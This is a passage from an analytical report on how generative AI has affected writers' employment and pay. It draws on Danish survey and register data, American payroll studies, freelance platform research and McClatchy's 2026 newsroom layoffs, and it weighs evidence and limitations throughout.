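| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Encouragement from employers was associated with the biggest increase, although it costs almost nothing. Anyone can open ChatGPT, so permission may matter more than software. Where employers encouraged use, 18% of staff used a chatbot daily, compared with 7% where employers did nothing. Daily use was less than two percentage points higher where employers provided only a chatbot or only training. With all three, it was 28%.

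People who are enthusiastic about AI may be more likely to notice that their employer encourages it, so Humlum and Vestergaard also used the answers of colleagues at the same workplace. These also predicted a person's use of chatbots. They found that employers of similar age, size and productivity often had quite different policies. This matters for the pay results below, which compare similar workers whose use of AI differed.

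Users whose employer trained them but did not encourage them to use chatbots were about six percentage points less likely to say that chatbots saved them time than users whose employer did neither. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that such training aimed to prevent misuse. Another likely reason is that people who start using chatbots unprompted tend to be those who gain most from them, and training brings in others who gain less.

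### New tasks

Some of the time that chatbots save goes into work that didn't exist before. Among users whose employer had done nothing to promote AI, 8% had taken on new kinds of task because of it, compared with about 17% where employers were more active.

Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workers' descriptions of these tasks. About 42% of the AI-related ones involved producing material, such as ideas, drafts or data analysis. 35% involved checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules, and 26% involved fitting the tools into existing work. Marketing professionals described prompting a chatbot repeatedly for product descriptions and social media posts, then checking the results suited the brand. Journalists' new tasks included fact-checking AI text and using AI to suggest story angles or interview questions.

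The rewrite specialist's job in Cleveland consists entirely of such tasks. In Denmark they were usually added to existing jobs. Even among people who didn't use AI, about 4% reported extra work because of chatbots, rising to 10% among teachers, who had to deal with pupils' use of them.

### Journalists gained less time than marketers

The figures below cover only people who had used a chatbot at work, so the 67% who saved time is a share of the journalists who had used one, not of all journalists.

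| Reported by users | Journalists | Marketing professionals | All 11 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots saved them time | 67% | 90% | 76% |
| Saved over an hour on the days they used one | 11% | 33% | 16% |
| Improved the quality of their work | 39% | 70% | 53% |
| Made them more satisfied with their job | 13% | 29% | 20% |
| Time saved, as a share of all working hours | 2.5% | 6.1% | 3.0% |

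In a 40-hour week, the journalists saved an average of one hour and the marketers almost two and a half. These figures are rough because respondents chose from ranges such as 15 to 60 minutes, and Humlum and Vestergaard converted each range to a single number. The 67% could also be off by at least five points because there were so few journalists. The gap between the occupations is too large for this error to explain, and it is consistent with the larger share of text-to-text work in marketing.

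The Danish saving of an hour a week is compatible with the 40% time saving that Noy and Zhang measured. If a tool cuts 40% from tasks that take a reporter two and a half hours a week, it saves one hour. The Danish figure is harder to reconcile with the claim from Cleveland that the rewrite desk frees a full day a week, which is eight times as much. A larger saving is plausible there, since the desk takes over the drafting itself and the tools had improved by 2026. But the size of the gap is another reason to measure the saving rather than rely on the editors' estimate.

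### No measurable effect on pay or hours

Staff who use chatbots earn more than similar people who don't, but they already did before ChatGPT existed, so the gap isn't clear evidence that chatbots raised their pay. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement, and other users earned about 4% more.

Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to remove that head start, and found that users' and non-users' earnings grew at practically the same rate after November 2022 and that hours didn't change. The estimates rule out an average effect on pay of more than 2% in either direction.

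Workplaces that encouraged chatbots employed about as many people as they would have otherwise, again to within 2%, and hired and lost staff at similar rates.

The comparison between individuals includes only people who were still working in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so it would miss a marketer who lost a job to a chatbot in 2023 and left the field. The workplace comparison partly solves this because it follows everyone who was on staff before ChatGPT, including those who later left. Their total hours were no lower at workplaces that encouraged AI.

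Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in any occupation, but their estimates for single occupations have wide margins of error, so the result is less certain for writers than for the whole group. Their chart of those estimates includes marketing but leaves out journalists, presumably because there were so few. *Study finds journalists are on AI frontline* (Waugh, 2025) reported an earlier version of the study as a sign that AI may harm newsrooms less than feared, but 325 journalists are a small sample for that conclusion.

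The only change in the official records was that users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, most clearly IT support. Those who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, including workers who stayed in the same occupation. People often change occupation because the new one pays better, so the 12 points can't be attributed to AI.

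### Why saving time didn't raise pay

The savings may be too small to show up in pay. The study would have detected the rise if employers had passed on the full 3%, but passing on half would have raised pay by only 1.5%, which is within the margin of error. The result therefore doesn't rule out that employers shared a modest part of the gains.

But this doesn't explain why people who said they saved more than an hour a day got no detectable raise either. A daily user who saves 90 minutes of an eight-hour day saves almost a fifth of their working time. Humlum and Vestergaard consider it possible that these people overestimated their savings. About 98% of users themselves said AI had made no difference to their earnings.

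Users also spent most of the saved time on work. About 85% of those who saved time spent some of it on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. The figures were almost identical for journalists and marketers. This explains why hours didn't fall, but one might still expect the extra output to raise pay eventually, since a more productive marketer is worth more to a rival firm.

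Slow pay negotiations are a weaker explanation. Most Danish workers negotiate with their employer every year, so most had at least one chance to ask for more. Teachers' pay is largely fixed by national agreements, whereas marketing firms have much more freedom to reward individuals. If rigid pay had been holding back gains, marketers' pay should have risen more than teachers', particularly as marketers saved far more time, but any such difference was too small to detect.

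Some marketers might also accept the same pay because AI makes their jobs more pleasant. But only 13% of the journalists who used chatbots said AI had made them more satisfied, and Press Gazette reported that in Britain, job enjoyment was lowest among the journalists who used AI most.

The Danish result may also be out of date, since the pay records stop in December 2024, about a year before the Cleveland desk opened. People who had started using ChatGPT by late 2023 showed no pay gain either, so an extra year of use made no difference with the tools of that time. Small time savings, mostly used for more work, probably explain most of the Danish result. Whether this still holds with AI agents is an open question.

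### Fewer young people in exposed jobs in America

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time staff each month. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared the top two-fifths with the rest.

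Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. That gap was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by 6%. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people did not leave those jobs more often than before. A graduate who would have become a junior copywriter may therefore never see a job advertised, and this would not be recorded as a layoff. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, though the records omit bonuses and commission.

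The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do the task for them. Where people mainly use it to learn or to improve their own work, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this distinction from Anthropic's data on how people use its chatbot, Claude. Chen and Chan's experiment made a similar comparison between AI as a ghostwriter and AI as a critic. If the pattern holds for writers, juniors who mostly produce drafts are at greater risk than those who mostly interview people.

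But the study gives no separate figure for writers, and one of its checks suggests the 19% may not apply to them. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how many graduates each occupation employs, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell from 18 points to 9. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made much less difference. Journalism and much of marketing probably belong to that group. Part of the apparent effect of AI may come from a poor job market for graduates in general, though AI may itself have made that market poor, since it is good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach.

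Two other checks give mixed results. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT, but by November 2022 they were back to about their 2018 and 2019 levels, and they have since dropped well below them. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a government survey, compared with 13 in the payroll records. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, the sectors that include publishers and advertising agencies.

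Findings from other research are mixed. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, notes that American and British studies found similar falls in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which updates the payroll figures every month, cites an American study that found rising employment in more exposed sectors up to 2024.

### The Danish reply

Young people's jobs in journalism and marketing declined in Denmark too. People aged 22 to 25 held few of these jobs to begin with, about 5.5% in journalism and 6.7% in marketing in October 2022.

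Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline in young staff was no steeper at workplaces that had adopted AI. The American team couldn't check this because ADP's records don't identify firms. Across the exposed occupations, the share of staff aged 22 to 25 fell by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of roughly 8%. The largest effect of encouraging AI that is consistent with the data is a third of a percentage point, and only 43% of workplaces encouraged it. Multiplying the two gives 0.14 points, so employers' encouragement of AI can account for at most about a quarter of the decline.

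This is good evidence against the simplest story, in which a firm buys a chatbot and stops hiring juniors. It is weaker evidence that AI played no part. An advertising agency that bans chatbots might still hire fewer juniors because its clients now use AI to write their own product descriptions. Other employers might freeze hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. Hiring would then fall at firms with and without AI, and comparing them would not reveal AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise similar doubts about studies of this type.

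The 11 occupations Humlum and Vestergaard studied accounted for a steady 20% of all hours worked in Denmark, so AI can't have done much damage to them as a whole. But that figure covers all ages, and a fall in hiring of people in their early twenties would barely affect it.

In the American states where people use Claude most, young people's employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19%. The fall was smallest in the states that use Claude least. AI could explain this, but so could other differences between states, such as how many technology firms they have.

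### What is known after 2024

The American records run a year and a half past the Danish ones, and the gap for young workers widened in that time. If writing jobs followed the average for exposed work, the outlook for junior writers has worsened since Humlum and Vestergaard's data ended, while experienced writers have been much less affected. Neither study tests this, because the Danish data end too early and the American study doesn't separate writers from other occupations.

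Newer information from newsrooms covers how they use AI but not what they pay. NCTJ's *The use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (2026), a study from the British body that oversees journalism training, found that everyone consulted used AI, but that most newsrooms were taking an approach of "cautious innovation". Some used it to write formulaic items from press releases, work that has traditionally gone to trainees. Many of those consulted thought that a poor understanding of what AI can do, especially among senior managers, was holding newsrooms back. This is surprising, because British journalists with the most managerial authority were also the most likely to use AI every day. Perhaps using AI for their own tasks, such as email, teaches managers little about how to reorganise a newsroom around it.

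## What has happened to freelance writers' work and pay?

Freelance writers have lost work since ChatGPT came out, and the losses have grown. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed almost 50,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing websites, from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, translators, whose work was the most exposed to AI, won about 7% fewer contracts relative to freelancers in unexposed work. In the final year the gap was 9.6%. By contrast, Danish employees who used chatbots saw no measurable change in pay or hours up to the end of 2024.

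Most of this evidence concerns people who write web articles and marketing copy. Freelance reporters usually pitch stories directly to editors, so we can learn little about them from the platforms' records.

### Why freelance platforms show effects first

A company that needs a product description posts the job on a platform such as Upwork or Fiverr. Freelancers send proposals, the client picks one, and the platform records the contract, the payment and the client's review. If the client decides to use a chatbot next time, it doesn't post the job. A firm with a copywriter on staff can't adjust so quickly, because the copywriter also goes to meetings and answers emails, and may have a right to notice. Freelance jobs also suit language models because, according to Ramp (2026), a company that sells software for managing business spending, they are usually well-defined tasks that need little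 knowledge of the client's business.

Platform records let researchers follow individual freelancers month by month, which few payroll sources allow for people who work for many clients. Because work on platforms changes quickly, the records can show the effects of AI early, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to the size of the effect on ordinary jobs.

### The first months after ChatGPT

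Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied 79,322 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared freelancers who offered writing, proofreading and copy-editing with those in trades that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings on the platform by 5.2%, relative to the others.

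The 2% figure is probably too low. Hui and colleagues used a formula that allows for months in which a freelancer started no job, but its results are close to true percentages only when the numbers are large, and the average freelancer started a job only every two or three months. In their simpler figures, the chance that a writer started any job in a given month dropped by about a tenth, and writers who did find work got 4.7% fewer jobs. Together these imply a fall of roughly 14% in the number of jobs.

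Hui and colleagues sorted freelancers by past jobs, past earnings, client ratings and hourly rates, and found that ranking higher on any of these measures did not clearly protect writers. Some of the results suggest that stronger writers did worse, though many of the differences could be due to chance. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary for general readers, the same researchers say without qualification that top freelancers lost more, which is a stronger claim than their tables support. One possible reason for larger losses among top writers is that ChatGPT helps weaker writers most, as Noy and Zhang found. Another is that the best writers kept charging high prices after a cheap substitute had appeared.

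Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted job posts on a leading platform instead of following individual freelancers. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that AI can easily automate had fallen by 21% relative to more manual work, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report a fall of about 30% for writing alone. Part of the gap between these results and Hui's comes from what each team counted. If some writers give up, those who remain share the jobs that are left, so the average writer loses less than the market does. Clients also post jobs without hiring anyone, so the numbers of posts and contracts can change by different amounts.

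Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20–50%. Demand fell most for short jobs, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). This may be because hiring someone for a short job takes a lot of time relative to the fee. If a client spends half an hour choosing a writer and explaining the product for a $40 description, that time is worth almost as much as the fee, and a chatbot removes most of that effort. Demand rose for skilled freelancers in work that complements AI, such as machine-learning programming, but fell for beginners in the same fields.

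Fewer jobs also meant more competition for each one. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu et al., 2023) found that both job posts and bids fell in work exposed to language models, but bids fell less. Some freelancers used ChatGPT to move into programming, where the average job was worth about $345, compared with $239 for other work. Most of those who moved already had high ratings and earned more per bid, so this option offered little help to struggling copywriters.

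| Study | Platform and dates | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, Jan 2022–Apr 2023 | Trades less affected by ChatGPT | Writers' jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | A leading platform, to eight months after ChatGPT's release | More manual work | Posts −21% for writing and coding, about −30% for writing |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | A leading platform, Sept 2021–Aug 2023 | Work less exposed to language models | Fewer posts, more bids for each |
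| Siddiq and Zhang | Upwork, Jan 2021–Mar 2026 | Unexposed work | Contracts −7.0% in the most exposed work, −9.6% in the final year |

Qiao, Rui and Xiong, in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, offer a theory of why some freelancers gain from AI and others lose. While a tool is mediocre, clients still need the freelancer, who uses it to work faster. Once clients can use the tool on their own, each improvement reduces the freelancer's work. In their data, from May 2022 to October 2023, translators lost work and earnings while web developers gained both. When they looked separately at the arrival of GPT-4, they found that some kinds of work had switched from gains to losses and none had switched the other way. If the theory is right, a stronger model won't bring back the lost writing jobs, and it might cause similar losses in other trades.

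### Could something else explain the fall?

Demand for online freelancers boomed during the pandemic and then weakened. Because these studies compare trades with one another, the slump would distort their results only if it hit writing harder than the other trades. Hui and colleagues found similar trends among writers and the comparison group before ChatGPT's release, but their data cover less than a year before it. They also compared writers' results with the same months a year earlier, which accounts for seasonal changes such as summer holidays but not for a slump.

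The better evidence against a slump as the cause comes from freelance illustrators and designers. Image generators came out in spring and summer 2022, months before ChatGPT, and these freelancers then lost 2.1% of their jobs and 5.2% of their earnings. To explain the losses in both groups, a slump would have had to hit designers first and writers some months later, by almost the same amount.

Clients and writers might also have moved off the platform to avoid its fees. Hui and colleagues cite research showing that few freelancers use several platforms and that online hiring is a poor substitute for offline hiring, but it dates from 2017. Such moves would explain the results only if writers also left in greater numbers than other freelancers just as ChatGPT appeared. It is harder to account for people who closed their accounts, because both Upwork studies started from the profiles that were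 visible at the end, in April 2023 and March 2026. Some of those people presumably left because they ran out of work, and others because they found something better.

The most serious difficulty in these studies is the choice of comparison group. If AI cut writers' jobs by 10% and raised web developers' jobs by 5%, a study comparing the two would report a loss of 15%. Hui and colleagues treat their estimates as a minimum because they assume that ChatGPT hurt the other trades slightly, if at all. Qiao's results for web developers show that this assumption can fail. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the direction of the effect on writing isn't in much doubt, since it appears with several comparison groups and in simple counts of posts.

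### What the 2025 and 2026 data show

Newer figures show a larger fall. Vollna, a company that tracks freelance platforms, analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork posts from 2025 and found that writing posts had fallen by 32% and translation posts by 20%, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). But IT and networking posts fell by 27%, and 11 of the 12 main categories shrank, so much of the fall in writing posts reflects a general decline on the platform, which AI may have contributed to.

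Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, better separate changes in writing work from changes across Upwork by measuring writing's share of all job posts. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall. Their share then fell by nearly a third, from about 1.8% in the first half of 2025 to 1.3% a year later. Huxiu reports that posts across the platform fell by 19.1% in the first half of 2026. If both figures compare the same periods, content-writing posts fell by about 44% in one year.

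Content writing made up 14.5% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork posts. Chin and colleagues suggest that people now draft for themselves the blog posts and product descriptions they would once have commissioned, though they don't claim to have proved it. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which would both prefer to show that AI and freelancers complement each other, so their figures on writing are more credible because they run against the companies' interest. Work that is popular on ChatGPT tends to lose share on Upwork, but 20 of the 63 kinds of work they compared didn't fit this pattern. Web development, which few people in the sample used ChatGPT for, lost more of its share than any other category in the latest year.

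OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which announced the study, emphasises that posted budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for similar work without AI. Few copywriters will benefit, because AI-generated written content became less common even among AI-related posts between 2023 and 2025, while video production and social media campaigns became more common. Upwork's own earlier research, which called the replacement of freelancers "real, but narrow", found that freelancers earned over 40% more per hour for AI work. The company's Kelly Monahan told Axios, in *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), that the gains typically went to people with previous experience in the field, such as machine-learning experts.

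Work has shrunk most for beginners. According to Huxiu, entry-level jobs fell from nearly 15% of Upwork projects in 2024 to under 9% in 2025, and their number dropped by another 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was affecting contracts worth $500 or less. New copywriters usually need small jobs like these to build up good reviews.

In the work most exposed to AI, freelancers' reputation on the platform, their education and past jobs, and how they described themselves also became less important for predicting how many contracts they would win after ChatGPT, while their hourly rate became more important. Siddiq and Zhang found this by building a prediction model for each quarter and measuring how much each of these four factors contributed. UCLA Anderson Review, a magazine from the researchers' own business school, adds that cheaper freelancers in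 such work were winning 7.9% more contracts by the end of the study.

Siddiq and Zhang argue that clients now see writers and translators as more interchangeable, because AI improves the work of the weaker ones. Their data can't rule out a change in the jobs. If clients give freelancers only the simple work and do the rest in-house, or the reverse, they will look for different qualities even if their opinion of freelancers hasn't changed. The profiles also date from March 2026, so a client hiring in 2022 may have seen a different rate or description.

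Researchers at HSE University in Moscow found a similar pattern outside the big American platforms. Freelance activity had shrunk in text work, with no comparable decline in marketing or programming, according to Ionina's *Izvestia* article *Злоба пера* (2026).

### The money companies spend on freelancers

Ramp can see what its customers pay freelance platforms and AI companies. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), a study by Ramp's director of applied sciences, tracked payments to seven platforms, including Upwork and Fiverr. The platforms' share of companies' spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. In *What the jobs report won't show*, a later Ramp newsletter, Moretti reports that the platforms' share was 0.10% in early 2026 and that 58.5% of the companies that used freelancers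 in 2022 had stopped.

These figures exaggerate the effect of AI. Stevens included only companies that had paid a platform in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Many firms hire a freelancer for one project and then stop, and the sample excludes firms that started hiring in 2023 and could have replaced them. The platforms' share would therefore have fallen even without ChatGPT. It also falls whenever companies spend more on other things. Total payments to the platforms started shrinking only around the third quarter of 2024, which suggests that much of the earlier drop in their share came from growth in other spending.

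Stevens also found that companies that had relied heavily on platforms cut their freelance spending more, and increased their AI spending more, than companies that had used them little. This is better evidence that companies replaced freelancers with AI than the falling share is. But the heaviest users' spending on platforms had been unusually high in late 2021, as Stevens acknowledges, so some of the drop may be a return to normal. Stevens also dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022, a month too early, though this matters little in a comparison that runs to 2025.

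In the study, the heaviest users spent only three cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from platforms, while moderate users spent 30 cents more. Neither figure includes the time of the employee who now does the prompting. If a $100 blog post is replaced by $3 of AI and half an hour of work by someone paid $40 an hour, it costs $23. That is still a large saving, but the post costs about a quarter of its old price, not 3%.

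The payments also cover design, programming and everything else the platforms sell, so none of this is specific to writing. Stevens also says that the results don't show a fall in total employment. A reader commenting on *AI's First Substitution*, a Ramp economist's post about the study, objected that platforms are only the bottom of the freelance market, and suggested looking at the tax forms that American companies file for contractors. An experienced copywriter with a few regular clients who pay by bank transfer would not show up as a freelancer in Ramp's figures. Ramp also stands to gain from the attention, since it sells companies a way to see and control their spending.

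### How the change reaches a writer

Accounts collected by Brian Merchant show that a writer can keep a client but end up editing AI drafts for less pay instead of writing. According to Willison, one copywriter in this position had gone from feeling valued to being "relegated to someone who edits AI", and was still working through the loss of self-worth. Platform figures can miss this change because the writer might have as many contracts as before.

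A hypothetical copywriter writes ten articles a month, each for a different client, for $200 apiece. Three clients replace the copywriter with a chatbot, and three more send AI drafts to edit for $100 each. The number of jobs falls by 30%, from ten to seven, but the copywriter's income falls by 45%, from $2,000 to $1,100. In Hui's study, earnings also fell by more than the number of jobs.

Job listings for cleaning up AI output have risen by 87%, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026), but freelancers say that clients offer too little for the work. We can't tell from this percentage how many writers the work could support, because the market may have been small to begin with.

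Writers who use AI can work faster, but so can their competitors. *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, which is about freelancers in Bangladesh, points out that many of them use the same tools that clients can use instead of hiring them, in a market that already has far more workers than jobs. If every writer can do twice as much and clients want less, prices will probably fall. Yiu, Seamans and Raj found, in a study described by Knowledge at Wharton, that some freelancers have tried to avoid this by moving away from their old field and bidding for more valuable contracts. Chin and colleagues, drawing on the same research, note that specialised experience can make such a move harder.

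First-hand accounts can't establish why a particular client left, because clients rarely explain and the writer can't see whether they bought a chatbot subscription, lost their own customers or found someone cheaper. Tepfenhart (2026) gave up freelance writing after 20 years and, in *AI Didn't Kill My Writing Jobs. People Did*, blames other people rather than AI. Merchant's contributors, who work in the same trade, blame AI tools. Both may be right about their own clients, and a market with fewer jobs and more bidders for each would make clients harder to deal with even if nobody mentioned AI.

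Merchant also probably did not hear from copywriters whose clients tried a chatbot, failed to fix its draft, and came back paying the full rate.

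## Is AI behind job cuts in newsrooms and agencies?

Unlike freelancers, who lose work one contract at a time, staff tend to lose their jobs in announced rounds of layoffs, and newsrooms and advertising groups announced many of these in 2026. Falling revenue, debt and mergers explain most of the largest rounds better than AI does. Software clearly took over jobs at some American television companies, but mostly in the control room, and it may not have been generative AI. AI may also have led to job cuts indirectly by reducing the number of readers who reach news sites from Google, though it is unclear how many jobs were lost this way.

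### Four explanations that employers mix up

A publisher might cut staff because AI now does their work, because AI summaries in search results have reduced its income, or because it wants the money for AI projects. Or it might have needed to cut staff anyway and blamed AI because that sounds better than falling sales. Each explanation should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | How it works | Evidence that would support it |
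|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | A tool takes over tasks, so the employer needs fewer people | The same work continues without the people who used to do it |
| AI search summaries cut income | Readers get their answer on Google's page and don't click, so the publisher sells fewer advertisements and subscriptions | Articles appear in search results as often as before but get fewer clicks |
| Money moves to AI | The employer pays for AI projects out of the wage bill | Spending on AI rises as spending on staff falls |
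| AI is an excuse | The employer was going to cut anyway | Cuts began before the tools arrived, and similar employers without them cut just as much |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and employers often choose words that fit them all. USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, cut staff in September 2026. *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026) quotes its spokesperson, Lark-Marie Antón, who cited "evolving audience behaviors, changing market dynamics and advances in technology". The first two reasons could also have explained newspaper cuts in 2010, and "advances in technology" could mean either Google's summaries or a tool that writes headlines.

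### The decline before ChatGPT, and the yearly totals

American newspapers have been shrinking for two decades. Noveck traces this first to the internet and the loss of classified advertising, and then to social media and changing reading habits. McClatchy went bankrupt in 2020, and the hedge fund Chatham Asset Management bought it. A newspaper that cuts staff in 2026 would therefore probably have made some form of cuts without AI.

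Two organisations publish running counts of announced job cuts. Press Gazette's *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) covers journalism jobs in Britain and the United States. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives American figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs.

| Announced job cuts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
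| Journalism, UK and US (Tobitt) | about 6,000 | at least 3,875 | at least 3,434 | – |
| All media, US, January to November (Blumenfeld) | – | – | 17,163 | 6,305 |
| News only, US, January to November (Blumenfeld) | – | – | 2,254 | 2,450 |

The trend in American media job cuts depends on which employers are counted. Media cuts fell by 63% in 2026, but cuts at news organisations, which are part of the media total, rose by 9%. The fall came from other media companies, whose cuts dropped from about 14,900 to 3,900. Different definitions probably also explain why two counts for 2025 disagree. RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* (2026) repeats a Cision figure showing that cuts in radio, television, newspapers and digital media rose by 18% that year, while Tobitt's count fell by 11%.

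Tobitt's count of job cuts was highest in 2023, when newsrooms had barely begun to use generative AI, and fell over the next two years as use of the tools spread. If AI were replacing journalists on a large scale, we would expect the count to have risen. But these counts include only announced cuts, not vacancies left unfilled, and American payroll records suggest that young workers in jobs exposed to AI have been hurt mainly by reduced hiring.

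### What McClatchy cut

On 10 September 2026 McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised journalists and other media workers at 17 publications. They made up 40% of the union's McClatchy members according to the NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026), or about 30% according to Noveck. The total number of layoffs is higher, because the union's count excludes editors and any cuts at the chain's 13 non-union papers.

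The *Idaho Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving a staff of nine, according to Mills Rodrigo. The *Miami Herald* lost between a quarter and a third of its newsroom, including its city hall reporter and everyone who covered neighbouring Broward County. Its Spanish-language sister paper, *El Nuevo Herald*, lost all its writers.

Greg Farmer, the McClatchy executive in charge of local news, told staff in a memo that the company had maintained its spending on local reporters for five years, had measured the results, and could not continue "where subscriber interest does not support the investment". Patton (2026) reports in *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* that revenue from readers had fallen by 41% while spending on local news stayed flat. An unnamed person close to the decision told the *New York Times* that the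 layoffs were not about AI and attributed them to "business performance in some areas".

Eight weeks later, the company's executives talked about little except AI at an online staff meeting on 6 November, according to audio obtained by Nieman Lab, which covers the news business. They said that paid digital subscribers had fallen by 17% in a year and unique visitors by 39%. They presented Project Catalyst, a plan to build AI agents into the company's daily work, from legal review and finance to publishing. The plan includes four new websites, on true crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sport, which will use technology from McClatchy's AI subsidiary, Trend Hunter.

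### Has AI taken over the work at McClatchy?

As far as anyone can tell, AI mostly hasn't taken over the work of people who lost their jobs, because much of that work is no longer done. McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent rewrites articles that reporters have already written, so it can't replace a reporter who attends council meetings. McClatchy's paper in Tacoma no longer has a reporter for city hall or the local schools, and nothing suggests that software now covers either.

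Two of the cuts in Miami are more plausible cases of AI replacing staff. The *Herald* lost its whole audience team, and such teams usually write headlines, newsletters and social media posts, which a language model can write from a finished article. *El Nuevo Herald* could fill its pages with machine translations of the *Herald*'s English stories. No one has shown that either replacement happened, but a reader could look for signs of it.

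The detector company Originality.ai estimated that AI may have generated up to 20% of recent articles in McClatchy's papers, according to *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). This is weaker evidence that AI caused job cuts than it may seem, because many of those articles may be extra versions of staff stories, and no reporter would otherwise have written those versions.

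### Lost search traffic

When Google answers a question with an AI summary, fewer people need to open the article it came from. A local paper then shows fewer advertisements and has fewer chances to sell a subscription. A 39% fall in visitors alongside a 17% fall in subscribers fits this explanation, because subscribers are more likely to go straight to the site, while occasional readers often arrive through a search.

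Other causes could produce the same pattern. Nieman Lab gives no cause for the fall and says only that the industry blames AI for lost traffic. The newsletter Status reported that McClatchy closed its entire real-time news operation in November 2025, at the start of the same twelve months. That desk produced the quick stories people search for, so closing it may have lost the company some of these visitors.

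The size of the fall is also a problem for this explanation. If half of McClatchy's visitors used to come from search, search traffic would have had to drop by 78% to cause a 39% fall on its own. If four in five came from search, a 49% drop would be enough. McClatchy could settle much of this from its own records, because Google tells publishers how often their pages appear in results and how often people click on them.

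Search summaries can't explain the whole fall in consumer revenue either. If the 41% covers the five years in Farmer's memo, the decline began in about 2021, and Google didn't make the summaries generally available in the US until May 2024.

### Moving money to AI, or paying debts

Mills Rodrigo argues that these layoffs are different because McClatchy is investing in AI instead of reporters and editors. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the *Sacramento Bee*, made a similar point in Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* (2026), describing the company's investments in AI products as huge. McClatchy is privately owned and hasn't published what it spends on them.

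The executives' remarks suggest that debt is the more pressing demand on the money. Joe Settineri, the chief financial officer, told the November meeting that debt payments take much of the company's profit, and compared them to a mortgage. He also said McClatchy had to stabilise its existing business before the AI projects could succeed. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said Project Catalyst would "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". So the executives seem to expect AI to save money soon, and some of the savings will probably go to lenders.

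### How far to believe McClatchy's denial

McClatchy had legal reasons not to mention AI. Its papers in Washington State and Idaho had ratified a union contract in July 2026 that bars the company from replacing staff with AI. Under the *Bee*'s contract, the introduction of AI cannot lead "directly" to layoffs, though Lange says that word leaves a lot of leeway. A manager who attributed the layoffs to AI would have given the unions grounds to challenge them, so the anonymous denial is weak evidence that AI was not behind the cuts.

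Financial explanations for layoffs call for the same caution. McClatchy told the Idaho union that it was not laying people off because it was unable to pay wages, which is hard to reconcile with Dorsey's talk of keeping the business afloat. One possible explanation is that an American employer that says in bargaining that it cannot pay may have to show the union its accounts.

The company's figures give stronger support to Farmer's other reason, weak interest from subscribers, but Richard Tofel disputes Farmer's account of what McClatchy tried. In *McClatchy, Cutting Newsrooms, Says the Quiet Part Out Loud* (2026), Tofel argues that flat spending through five years of inflation was really a cut of about a fifth, and that McClatchy had also closed its Washington bureau. Readers were paying for less journalism, he reasons, so their departure doesn't show that investing in journalism fails.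 Tofel has a point, but the cut is probably too small to explain all of the fall in consumer revenue, which was about half after inflation.

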